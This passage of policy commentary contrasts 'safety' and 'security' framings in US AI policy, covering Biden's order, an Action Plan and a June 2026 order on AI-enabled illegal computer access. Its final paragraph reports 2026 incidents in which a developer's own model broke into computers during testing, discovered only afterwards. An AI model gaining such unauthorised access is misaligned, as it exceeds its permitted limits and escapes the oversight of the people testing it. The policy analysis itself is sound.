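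This criticism also applies to the Action Plan, which dealt with unpredictable models mainly by funding research on the models themselves. It applies to much of Biden's policy too, because the reporting duty covered what a model could do, not how a hospital might use it. Biden's order did at least assign some agencies to look for ordinary failures. That work is easy to overlook under a policy built around security, because ordinary failures involve no adversary.

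Dobbe's own idea of safety, though, includes protecting democratic institutions and the planet, which is so broad that critics can complain "safety" is a cover for a political programme. A definition limited to injuries and other serious harm from systems in use would be easier to defend and would still include the hospital.

Neither of the two words fully covers the incidents of 2026, in which the intruder was a developer's own model. In the June order, Trump told prosecutors to pursue "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access" a computer. That instruction fits a criminal who uses a chatbot to break in, but it is much less clear whom prosecutors should pursue when a model breaks in during a test and its developer learns about it afterwards.
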